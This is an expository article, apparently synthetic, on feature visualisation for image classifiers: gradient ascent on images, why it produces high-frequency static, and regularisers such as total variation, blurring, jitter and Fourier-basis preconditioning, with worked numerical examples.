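# Feature visualisation for image classifiers, and whether training can make it clearer

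## What feature visualisation is and what makes one good

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a technique for studying neural networks that classify images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, computes an image that makes that part respond strongly, and then looks at the image to try to work out what the part responds to. Researchers use the technique to debug classifiers and to form ideas about how a network gets from pixels to an answer. The simplest version produces images that look like noise. Better versions can produce clear images, but some of these are misleading.

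### Image classifiers and their parts

An image classifier takes in an image's pixels as an array of numbers and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ostrich", "bell pepper" or "dumbbell". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, usually sets the negative results to zero, and passes the results to the layer above. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights.

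A unit is one measurable element of such a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The smallest unit is a single neuron, which computes one weighted sum. In a convolutional layer, many neurons apply the same small filter at different positions in the image, and together they make up a channel. Researchers often treat a whole channel as the unit and add up or average its activation over all positions, partly because a network has far fewer channels than neurons. Even so, *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, counts over 5,000 channels in nine layers of Inception V1, a much-studied classifier also called GoogLeNet.

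*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) visualised a network with five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the lowest and 256 in each of the others. Above these are fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class. These raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The layer just below the last is called the penultimate layer. Its 4,096 activations are the network's final description of the image, because each logit is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

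Simonyan and colleagues set the network's weights by training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. For each photograph, the training procedure computes the training objective, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then computes the derivative of the objective with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction that makes the objective smaller. The same calculation can continue down to the pixels, which gives the input gradient that feature visualisation depends on. The input gradient is the derivative of an activation, a class score or a loss (the training objective's value for one image) with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which that number changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter.

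In a trained classifier, the lowest layers respond to edges and simple textures, the middle layers to more complex textures and patterns, and the highest convolutional layers to objects and their parts. People first saw this progression in synthesised images, which would be weak evidence on their own. *Learned Features* reports that a separate method, Network Dissection, found the same order by comparing channel activations with regions that people had labelled in real photographs.

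### Searching for images and synthesising them

In the 1950s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel studied what cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to by recording from them while showing the cat images. They found one cell that fired for edges at a certain orientation. The equivalent for a classifier is to run a large set of photographs through it and keep the ones that activate a unit most, commonly the top nine. These are the unit's natural exemplars.

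*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several problems with relying on existing images to show what activates a unit. The search takes a lot of computation, and the most informative image may not be in the collection. A set of nine images may show only one of several things that activate the unit, while a large set is hard to summarise in a single description. Most importantly here, if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether it responded to the bird or the branch. More photographs may not help much, since birds and branches tend to appear together.

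Synthesis gets around this by starting from an image that contains neither. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all images x of a fixed overall magnitude

Here h is the activation of the chosen unit and θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. The procedure fills the image with random values, computes the input gradient, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the last two steps. If a branch appears in the result, it should be because branch-like pixels raised the activation, not merely because branches accompany birds in photographs. This is the main argument for synthesis. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that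 only correlate with those causes.

In a well-known example from *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. A search through photographs would also have turned up arms, but it would not have shown whether the arms affected the score. The only constraint the paper describes placing on the image was that it should have statistics like those of natural images, for instance that neighbouring pixels should correlate. This carries no information about arms, so the arms very likely came from the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the training set had few or no dumbbells without somebody holding them.

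Natural exemplars still have advantages. They show a range of cases, including images that activate a unit only moderately, whereas plain optimisation gives one extreme. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images and pushed them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Natural exemplars supported this interpretation, and one was a photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Neither source of evidence is reliable alone. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*: a finite dataset may hold only weak or unstable evidence about a unit, while optimisation can reach very high activations with images unlike any photograph.

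Synthesising an image for a class also requires choosing whether to maximise the class's logit or its probability after the softmax. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, because the probability of "ostrich" can rise just by making every other class less likely, even if the image shows no ostrich. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why, and suggested that the softmax may be harder to optimise through. One argument for the probability, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" will probably also have a high one for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, so it may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

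Feature visualisation differs from attribution, which marks the regions of a given photograph that affected the network's output for that photograph. The result is called an attribution map or saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues introduced a simple version in the same paper as their class images. They computed the input gradient of the class score at the photograph, ignored the signs, and displayed the largest value among the colour channels for each pixel. This map shows the gradient computed once, at a real photograph, whereas feature visualisation follows the gradient for many steps (2,560 in most of the images by Olah and colleagues) and produces an image that isn't tied to any photograph. Some older papers use "feature visualisation" to mean attribution.

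### A short history

Erhan and colleagues named activation maximisation in 2009, working with small networks on 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images. They were surprised that most random starting points led to roughly the same picture for a given unit. This was no longer true for 20 × 20-pixel patches, and they doubted that the method would give such simple results for larger images. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a full ImageNet classifier in 2013, where the labels made it obvious which class each output represented.

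*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new regularisers, which are penalties or procedures that steer the optimisation away from unnatural images, because earlier attempts had produced less recognisable results. At Google the same year, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from existing photographs instead of noise and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. Google released the code as DeepDream, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall that it grew into a small art movement. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published their article in the online journal Distill, with visualisations of every channel of GoogLeNet, and it remains the standard reference for the method.

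### Three senses of quality

Erhan and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measure of how good these images were, and compared their results by eye. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that researchers still use many overlapping terms for what they want from an explanation, though it does treat understandability and fidelity to the network as separate dimensions. For feature visualisation, it helps to separate three properties that can make one image better than another.

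Recognisability is whether a person can name what the image shows. Most work on regularisers has aimed to improve recognisability, which is the easiest property to judge because a person only has to look at the image.

A visualisation has predictive value if it helps a person predict how the unit will respond to new images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) treat this as the meaning of "understanding" a unit. They argue that a visualisation has taught someone nothing meaningful about a unit if that person still can't tell even whether a new photograph will activate it strongly or weakly. Experiments with human participants can measure predictive value.

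A visualisation is faithful if it shows what drives the unit on ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful when its images activate the unit strongly, and they separately require those images to be close to natural ones.

A feature visualisation can be perfectly recognisable without being faithful to how the unit behaves on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built an example by starting with a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers and adding extra units to the network, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from images being synthesised. The new output unit responds to feathers as long as the input is a photograph. When someone runs feature visualisation on it, the detector switches the unit to a different signal, and the resulting image shows a donut. The donut is easy to recognise, but anyone who relied on it would make bad predictions, because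 the unit ignores donuts in photographs. The image would still meet the requirement that Zhou and colleagues call faithfulness, because it activates the unit strongly.

Geirhos and colleagues could do this to the entire last layer, and even make its units display the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Ordinary test results would hardly reveal the tampering. Rigging a network this way proves that the failure is possible, but how often something similar happens in untampered networks is an empirical question.

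An image can have one of these properties and lack another in less contrived cases too. The dog's head that Olah and colleagues synthesised is recognisable, and it is at least partly faithful because fur does drive that unit. Yet a person who had seen only that image would expect the unit to respond to dogs' heads and would be wrong about the spoon. Many other visualisations show patterns for which, according to *Learned Features*, people have no words or mental concept. Such a pattern is hard to recognise, but a person might still be able to pick out the photograph that resembles it, which would give it some predictive value.

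### Changing the drawing or changing the network

Nguyen and colleagues write the usual modern form of the optimisation as

x* = arg max [ a(θ, x) − R(x) ]

where a is the activation and R is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The formula has two places where someone could try to get a clearer picture. Most of the work in the history above went into R, or into better ways of searching for x, and left the weights θ alone. In other words, it improved the drawing procedure.

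R expresses an image prior, which is an assumption about what natural images look like. Olah and colleagues warn that when the prior is strong enough to give photorealistic results, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Making a picture more recognisable may therefore make it less faithful to the network, and viewers can't tell from the picture alone whether this has happened.

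The alternative is to change θ by training the classifier with a different objective or on different images, and then to draw with the same procedure as before. If the pictures get clearer, the improvement must come from the network, since nothing else has changed. Erhan and colleagues found an early hint that training matters when they trained two networks on the same image patches by different methods. They got gratings from the second layer of one and detectors for things like corners from the second layer of the other. Geirhos and colleagues argue that no visualisation of this kind can be guaranteed to describe an arbitrary network, so they suggest building networks with enough enforced structure to make the images reliable.

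Retraining produces a different network, so clear pictures of the new network reveal little about a classifier already in use. For people who can still choose how to train, the question is whether training can improve recognisability, predictive value or faithfulness, and whether improving one also improves the others. The best-known candidate is adversarial training, in which the network learns from a slightly altered version of each image, chosen to maximise the network's error, instead of the original.

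## Gradient ascent on the image, and why it produces noise

Without a regulariser, feature visualisation is the problem

x* = arg max a(x)

with the network's weights held fixed. GoogLeNet takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers to choose, so nobody can try every possible image. Researchers use gradient ascent instead, which repeats the update

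x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The step size η is a small positive number that the researcher picks by trial.

### One step of the ascent

Suppose the target is the "bell pepper" logit and the image is still random noise. The program first runs a forward pass, computing each layer from the image up to the logit and storing the activations. It then runs a backward pass, which starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At a convolutional layer, as Simonyan and colleagues show, the backward pass applies the layer's filter flipped, so each neuron's derivative spreads back over that neuron's inputs. Wherever the forward pass set a negative result to zero, the backward pass sets the derivative to zero too.

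The logit has a derivative with respect to every pixel. If the derivative for one pixel is 0.5 and the step size η is 0.1, the update brightens that pixel by 0.05, which by itself should raise the logit by about 0.025. The update darkens pixels with negative derivatives, which also raises the logit. These predictions hold only close to the current image, so the program has to compute new derivatives after every step, and too large a step can overshoot.

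The run ends when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. Erhan and colleagues stopped once the activation was barely rising, while *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every image. Either way, the result is at best a local maximum, so no small change to the image would raise the activation further, though a very different image might.

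The procedure also needs to keep pixel values from growing without limit. If a unit computes a weighted sum, doubling every pixel value doubles that sum, so there is no maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average magnitude of their training images. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image, subtracted a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values from the class score, and added the average training image at the end. Both methods limit the image's overall magnitude but don't favour smooth patterns over fine ones.

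### What to maximise

The same update works for any target that has a derivative with respect to the pixels. Write h(i, j, c) for the activation in a chosen layer at position (i, j) in channel c, S_k for the logit of class k, and p_k for its probability. The usual targets are then:

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | h(i, j, c) | What one filter responds to at one position |
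| Channel | Σ h(i, j, c) over all positions i, j | What that filter responds to anywhere in the image |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ h(i, j, c)² over all positions and channels | Whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | S_k | The evidence for class k |
| Class probability | p_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j) | Class k as opposed to the other classes |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel target. In practice, researchers either average a channel over all positions or pick the neuron at the centre, and Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe a drawback of each. A Sobel filter, for example, detects edges using weights that add up to zero. When its output is averaged over the image, each pixel away from the border is multiplied by every weight exactly once, so its contributions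 cancel and the average no longer depends on edges. For filters whose weights don't add up to zero, the average mostly reflects overall colour. Setting negative results to zero before averaging may avoid the problem. A single neuron avoids the cancellation, but only part of the image affects it, and the size of that part differs between layers and networks, which makes their pictures hard to compare. Reinbold and Westermann take the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and then average these values.

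Vision transformers also have a rough equivalent of channels. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi take the number at the same position in every patch's list, combine these numbers, and treat the result as a channel.

DeepDream exaggerates what is already in a photograph because its whole-layer target squares each neuron's activation h. The derivative of h² is 2h ∂h/∂x, so each neuron affects the update in proportion to its current activation. A neuron that responds weakly at first changes the image a little, the changed image activates it more, and it then has a larger effect on the next step. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, this brings out strokes and simple ornament in low layers and whole objects in high layers.

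A target can also combine several units, for example as a weighted sum of channels. In *Feature Visualization*, optimising an image for the sum of a black-and-white unit and a mosaic unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. Images optimised for random combinations also often looked interpretable, though less often than those for single units.

### Logits and probabilities

Researchers disagree about why logits generally give better-looking class images than probabilities. The standard explanation is that a probability can rise just because the other classes become less likely. For example, suppose "ostrich" has a logit of 5 and the other 999 classes have logits of 0. The softmax then gives "ostrich" a probability of about 13%. If the ascent pushes every other logit down to −5 and keeps the ostrich logit at 5, the probability rises to about 96%, although the evidence for an ostrich hasn't changed.

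Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and they took the visually weak results as confirmation of this explanation. The same results would fit the rival explanation, that the softmax makes the ascent harder. The derivative of the probability is

∂p_k/∂x = p_k (∂S_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂S_j/∂x)

With 1,000 classes and an image of noise, p_k may be around 0.001, which makes the first steps tiny. When p_k gets close to 1, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel and the ascent stalls. Maximising log p_k removes the factor p_k in front of the bracket, but the ascent still stalls when p_k gets close to 1.

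*Feature Visualization* describes an informal test. People making adversarial examples (images altered very slightly so that the network's output changes greatly) had a similar difficulty with the softmax and got around it by rewriting the target in a form known as LogSumExp. For feature visualisation, the rewritten target seemed no better than the raw probability. This is weak evidence against the rival explanation, because it comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. The article also notes that probabilities work well once a very strong image prior restricts the search to realistic images. Either explanation could account for that, since such a prior might block the unnatural patterns that suppress other classes, or might just make the search easier. Zhu and Cangelosi still gave the standard explanation in 2025.

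Nguyen and colleagues value probabilities for their selectivity, and a researcher can get this selectivity for the units of any layer, as well as for classes, by applying the softmax across that layer.

### What the plain procedure gives

In a typical example, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, with no image prior. CaffeNet is a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The final image activates the output unit strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only static.

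Researchers call such static high-frequency because the brightness rises and falls many times across the image, often from one pixel to the next. The broad outline of a pepper is low-frequency by comparison. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't get rid of the static. A long enough run tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

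In 2009, Erhan and colleagues used the same basic procedure and got interpretable pictures rather than noise. Their networks had no convolutional or pooling layers, which fits the idea that these layers cause the noise. But they also used tiny images, and they had trained one of their two types of network to reconstruct clean images from corrupted ones, so we can't tell from their results which difference mattered.

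### Checkerboards in the gradient

One cause of the noise is strided convolution, which shrinks an image by moving the filter more than one pixel at a time. In a single row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. On the backward pass, each placement of the filter passes a derivative back to the pixels it covered, so with equal weights and equal incoming derivatives, pixels 3 and 5 get twice as much as the pixels between them. In two dimensions the effects multiply, so some pixels get four times as much as others, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

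In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) trace the pattern to this uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the filter's width isn't a multiple of its stride. They studied it mainly in networks that generate images, where the same operation is part of the forward pass. Training could in principle find weights that even out the overlap, but it rarely did so completely. The pattern was present before training, and it often compounded across layers into checkerboards of several sizes.

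They also found that the checkerboard affected images made by following a gradient. When they ran DeepDream with the network in a fixed position relative to the image, the artifacts were severe. Shifting the position at every step weakened them, because the checkerboard fell on different pixels each time and partly cancelled out. DeepDream already included such shifts, and other visualisation methods adopted them too. They also trained an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that classifies images as real or generated and whose gradient is used to improve the generator. The generated images had strong two-pixel patterns when the discriminator's first layer was strided, but only very mild ones when it was an ordinary layer.

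Some of the DeepDream noise was less regular than a checkerboard, and Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused it. A pooling layer replaces each small block of activations, such as 2 × 2, with a single number. Average pooling outputs the mean of the block and, on the backward pass, gives each of the four positions a quarter of the derivative. Max pooling outputs the largest value, so the position that held it receives the entire derivative and the other three receive zero. Max pooling therefore turns a smooth gradient into isolated spikes.

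Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They split gradients into spatial frequencies and measured how quickly the strength fell as frequency rose. In ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the architecture produces these frequencies even without learning. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced them. The older VGG16 network gave similar results, and average pooling actively removed high frequencies there. Moving the max-pooling window one position at a time, so that it no longer shrank the image, also reduced them. Some high frequencies remained after the switch to average pooling, and the researchers think these may come from strides.

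These experiments show that strides and max pooling put high-frequency patterns into the gradient, but not how much of the static in a finished visualisation comes from the same source. Muzellec and colleagues examined single gradients to improve attribution maps, whereas a visualisation adds up hundreds or thousands of gradients. A checkerboard from strides stays on the same pixels and builds up from step to step. The spikes from max pooling can move, because a small change to the image can make a different position the largest in its block, so they may partly cancel. Even for attribution, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) calls pooling only the likely reason that gradient-based methods do poorly on convolutional networks.

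Vision transformers have no max pooling, and their gradients seem to be less affected by high-frequency noise. Muzellec and colleagues scored saliency maps by how well they picked out the pixels that affect the output. Filtering the high frequencies out of the gradient raised the score of the simplest maps from 0.18 to about 0.28 for ResNet50, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 for a vision transformer.

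The checkerboards come from a correctly calculated gradient. The network's output does depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours, at least for small changes. Muzellec and colleagues call the high-frequency part of the gradient noise because a filtered gradient predicted the effect of their test perturbations almost as well as the full one. But gradient ascent moves the image along the full gradient, and the high-frequency part of that movement does raise the activation if the step is small enough.

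### Sensitivity to patterns that photographs barely contain

The other main explanation concerns what the network has learned. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies and little in fine detail. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that networks still respond strongly to fine patterns, including some that help with classification but that people can't recognise. Gradient ascent can add more of these patterns than any photograph would contain. They cite earlier work to support this explanation but don't test whether it causes noisy visualisations.

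The same sensitivity would help explain adversarial examples, which can be made with the same procedure. If someone starts the ascent from a photograph of a school bus and maximises "ostrich", a slight change to the image can be enough for the network to label it an ostrich. Starting from random noise and continuing for longer produces the static. The shared procedure doesn't prove that the network relies on the same patterns in both cases, and *Feature Visualization* says only that the two phenomena seem closely related. It describes strides and pooling as an important part of the cause of the noise, but says that nobody fully understands why the noise appears.

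The architectural and learned explanations may also overlap. Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients could make adversarial examples worse, because a small change to a few highly weighted pixels would have a large effect. They hadn't investigated the idea.

A more general proposal is that taking a gradient itself produces the noise. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, just as differentiating sin(ωt) gives ω cos(ωt), whose amplitude grows with the frequency ω. However, the frequencies in this theorem describe how rapidly the network's output varies as the image changes, rather than patterns within the image, so the theorem doesn't explain the static by itself.

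### A worked example with 101 components

A simple calculation shows how learned sensitivity could produce noise even without strides or pooling. Suppose every image is a sum of 101 fixed patterns that don't overlap mathematically, so that the energy of the image (the sum of its squared pixel values) equals the sum of the squared sizes of its components. One pattern is smooth and has size s. The other 100 are fine detail and have sizes d₁ to d₁₀₀. The unit is linear, with a weight of 1.0 on the smooth component and 0.3 on each of the others:

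a = 1.0 s + 0.3 (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀)

For a linear unit, the image that gives the highest activation at a fixed energy is proportional to the weights, as Erhan and colleagues note for first-layer units. Each component's energy is therefore proportional to its squared weight, so the smooth component contributes 1.0² = 1 and the 100 fine components together contribute 100 × 0.3² = 9. Fine detail makes up 9/10 of the visualisation's energy, even though each fine component has less than a third of the smooth component's weight.

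Suppose that in this example's natural images, the smooth component has size 1 and each of the 100 fine components has size 0.05. The fine detail then has energy 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 out of a total of 1.25, or 20%. The unit's best image with the same total energy has a smooth component of about 0.35 and fine components of about 0.11. Compared with a natural image, it has roughly a third of the smooth pattern and twice as much of each fine one.

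The picture is also a poor guide to what the unit does on natural images. If the signs of the fine components vary independently from image to image, their contributions mostly cancel, and together they typically change the activation by about 0.3 × 0.05 × √100 = 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the smooth component. So on natural images the unit mainly detects the smooth pattern, even though its visualisation is mostly static. A better search wouldn't help, because in this example the image that maximises the activation really is mostly static.

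The same setup also has adversarial examples. Shifting each of the 100 fine components by −0.033, which is less than its natural size, cancels the smooth component's contribution of 1.0, because the combined effect is 0.3 × 100 × (−0.033), or about −1.0. This change has only about 9% of the image's energy. Getting the same effect through the smooth component would mean removing it, and it has 80% of the image's energy.

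Real classifiers aren't linear, but the example still describes a single step of the ascent. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the class score near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient, and the update adds a small multiple of those weights to the image. The weights change from one step to the next, and they depend on strides and pooling as well as on training. The values 1.0 and 0.3 are assumptions. How much weight a real network puts on fine detail depends partly on how it was trained, and adversarial training tries to change that weighting.

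## Smoothness penalties, random transformations and the Fourier basis

Researchers have designed several remedies for static by hand, using general knowledge about photographs.

A regulariser can be a penalty R(x), as in the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, or an operation r that the program applies to the image after each step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* uses an operation:

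x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Operations are more general than penalties. Any smooth penalty can be turned into an operation, a small step that lowers the penalty, but some useful operations don't correspond to any penalty.

### Penalties on pixel values

The L2 penalty is the one that Simonyan and colleagues subtracted from the class score:

R(x) = λ Σ xᵢ²

Here λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty's derivative for each pixel is 2λ times the pixel's value, so subtracting the penalty shrinks every pixel by the same fraction, γ, at each step. This operation is r(x) = (1 − γ)x, and *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used γ = 0.001. Pixel values here are differences from the average training image, so shrinking moves each pixel towards that average and keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture.

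The L2 penalty does little to reduce static, because it shrinks broad shapes and fine patterns by the same factor. In the example with 101 components, where the unit has a weight of 1.0 on the smooth pattern and 0.3 on each fine one, the best image is still proportional to the weights, so fine detail has 90% of the energy, as before.

The effect of the shrinking also depends on the step size η. If the gradient g stays constant, the image stops growing when each step adds as much as the shrinking removes, which happens at about ηg/γ. Halving η halves the magnitude of the final image, so a researcher who lowers η without changing γ strengthens the regularisation, perhaps without meaning to.

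Total variation targets static more directly, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, defines it as

TV(x) = Σ √[(x(c, i+1, j) − x(c, i, j))² + (x(c, i, j+1) − x(c, i, j))²]

where the sum runs over colour channels c, rows i and columns j. Consider a single row of 11 pixels. If the values alternate between 0 and 1, the total variation is 10. If they jump once from 0 to 1, it is 1, and if they rise from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, it is also 1. Total variation therefore penalises static heavily but doesn't favour a blurred edge over a sharp one.

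Total variation penalises every edge, so it also discourages real texture, such as fur. Its weight is hard to choose too. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, synthesised images for the class "ATM" and got noise with small weights and blur with large ones. Total variation also causes a numerical problem, because its derivative is undefined wherever a pixel equals both of the neighbours in the formula. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe how to avoid this by adding a small constant or using a more complicated solver.

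### Blurring the image or the gradient

Another way to remove static is to blur the image slightly after each step. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Baust and colleagues explain that blurring the image acts like a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In the row of 11 pixels, this penalty is 1 for the single jump but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the gradual rise. Unlike total variation, blurring therefore favours soft edges.

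The effect also accumulates, because every later step blurs what the first step added again. A hundred Gaussian blurs with a width of 1 pixel are equivalent to one with a width of 10. In the example, suppose each blur keeps 99% of the smooth component and 50% of each fine one. With a constant gradient, a component with weight w settles at ηwk/(1 − k), where k is the fraction that each blur keeps. This gives 99η for the smooth component and 0.3η for each fine one, so fine detail ends up with about 0.09% of the energy. Fine detail has 20% of the energy in the example's natural images, so this blur removes almost all of the legitimate detail along with the static.

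A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths within a region but not across its edges. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is a slight improvement over ordinary blurring. However, it adds a setting to tune, which determines how different two pixels must be before the filter treats them as lying on opposite sides of an edge.

The program can also blur the gradient and leave the image alone:

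x ← x + η G ∗ ∂a/∂x

Here G ∗ stands for the blur. Each step's contribution is now blurred only once. With the same blur as before, the smooth component grows by 0.99η per step and each fine component by 0.15η, so fine detail makes up about 70% of the energy. This is less than the 90% from plain ascent but far more than the 0.09% from blurring the image. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

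Baust and colleagues compared these options on the class "king crab" in VGG19. Filtering only the gradient gave just fine details. Filtering the image itself gave coarse structures as well, including people in the background holding the crab, as in some ImageNet photographs of this class. They also replaced the Gaussian with a filter that divides each frequency component by 1 + γω², where ω is the frequency and γ is now a constant that sets the amount of smoothing. This filter weakens high frequencies less steeply, and the details came out crisper, though they judged all these images by eye.

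### Random transformations

Jitter is the random shifting that weakened the checkerboards in DeepDream. At each step, the program shifts a copy of the image by a new random amount, computes the activation, and passes the gradient back to the original pixels. Over many steps, this approximately maximises the average activation over all the shifts.

Suppose a neuron's activation depends on a pattern that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. A shift of one pixel reverses the pattern's effect. Of the 33 horizontal shifts from −16 to 16 pixels, 17 leave the effect unchanged and 16 reverse it, so the average effect is 1/33 of the original. A broad shape, by contrast, keeps most of its effect under small shifts.

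Jitter mainly removes fine patterns that work only in one exact position, such as those that depend on how strides and pooling windows line up with the pixels. If a channel detects a sharp edge wherever it appears, shifting the edge barely changes the channel's total activation, so jitter can preserve edges that blurring would soften.

Random rotation and scaling do the same for patterns that depend on an exact angle or size. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of one side by about 10 pixels, and a 5% enlargement moves it by 5 to 6 pixels. Neither moves the centre, so without jitter they would do little to reduce static there. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general method for reducing high frequencies. Transformations should work less well for units that depend on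 exact position, angle or size, because the average includes many copies that do not activate the unit.

*Plug-In Inversion* applies the same idea to colour. Its ColorShift transformation multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7, then shifts it by a random amount. With ColorShift, the weight of the total-variation penalty hardly mattered in the "ATM" test, and the method worked even without the penalty. The test used a robust model (one trained to withstand small perturbations), which is typically easier to visualise. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that ColorShift prevents the ascent from getting a high score from natural-looking colours alone, so it has to produce meaningful shapes. However, the colours in the final image are unnatural.

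### Searching in the Fourier basis

Plain gradient ascent treats each pixel value as a separate number, although neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values. The program can instead describe the image by a different list of numbers z, chosen so that in photographs these numbers are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. A fixed matrix M turns them back into pixels:

x = Mz

*Feature Visualization* builds M from two parts, one for spatial patterns and one for colours. The spatial part uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. If neighbouring pixels are equally correlated everywhere in the image, the strengths of these waves are uncorrelated. In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, so M multiplies each number in z by the typical strength of its wave, which gives all frequencies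 equal energy when measured in z.

The colour part is needed because a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and recorded them in a 3 × 3 matrix C. The Cholesky decomposition finds a triangular matrix L such that C = LLᵀ, where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying three uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1, by L gives red, green and blue values with the correlations in C.

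A small calculation shows how this changes the ascent. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Mᵀg, where g is the ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels. A step of η along it changes the image by

Δx = η M Mᵀ g

For colour alone, M Mᵀ is C. Suppose two colour channels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the gradient is (1, 1), which brightens both channels, the step is proportional to (1.9, 1.9). If the gradient is (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other, the step is proportional to (0.1, −0.1). The first step is 19 times as large because the two channels usually vary together.

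The step still goes uphill, because its dot product with the gradient is η|Mᵀg|², which can't be negative. The optima also stay the same. M is invertible, so every image corresponds to exactly one z, and a z that maximises a(Mz) gives an image that maximises a(x). This change of coordinates is called preconditioning. Blurring the gradient is another example, with the blur in place of M Mᵀ.

In the example with 101 components, the program uses the natural sizes as its scales, which are 1 for the smooth component and 0.05 for each fine one. The first step changes a component with scale s and weight w by an amount proportional to s²w. This is 1² × 1.0 = 1 for the smooth component and 0.05² × 0.3 = 0.00075 for each fine one. The 100 fine components together have an energy of 100 × 0.00075², or about 0.00006, compared with 1 for the smooth component. Fine detail therefore makes up less than 0.01%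 of the energy of this step, compared with 90% for plain ascent.

The result depends on how long the ascent runs. Suppose the program also subtracts the L2 penalty on the pixels, so that the example has a maximum. As before, fine detail makes up 90% of the best image's energy. In the new coordinates, each fine component approaches its final value at 0.05² = 1/400 of the smooth component's rate. When the smooth component is 99% of the way there, each fine one is only about 1% of the way, and fine detail makes up about 0.1% of the energy. If the program runs for 400 times as many steps, the static comes back.

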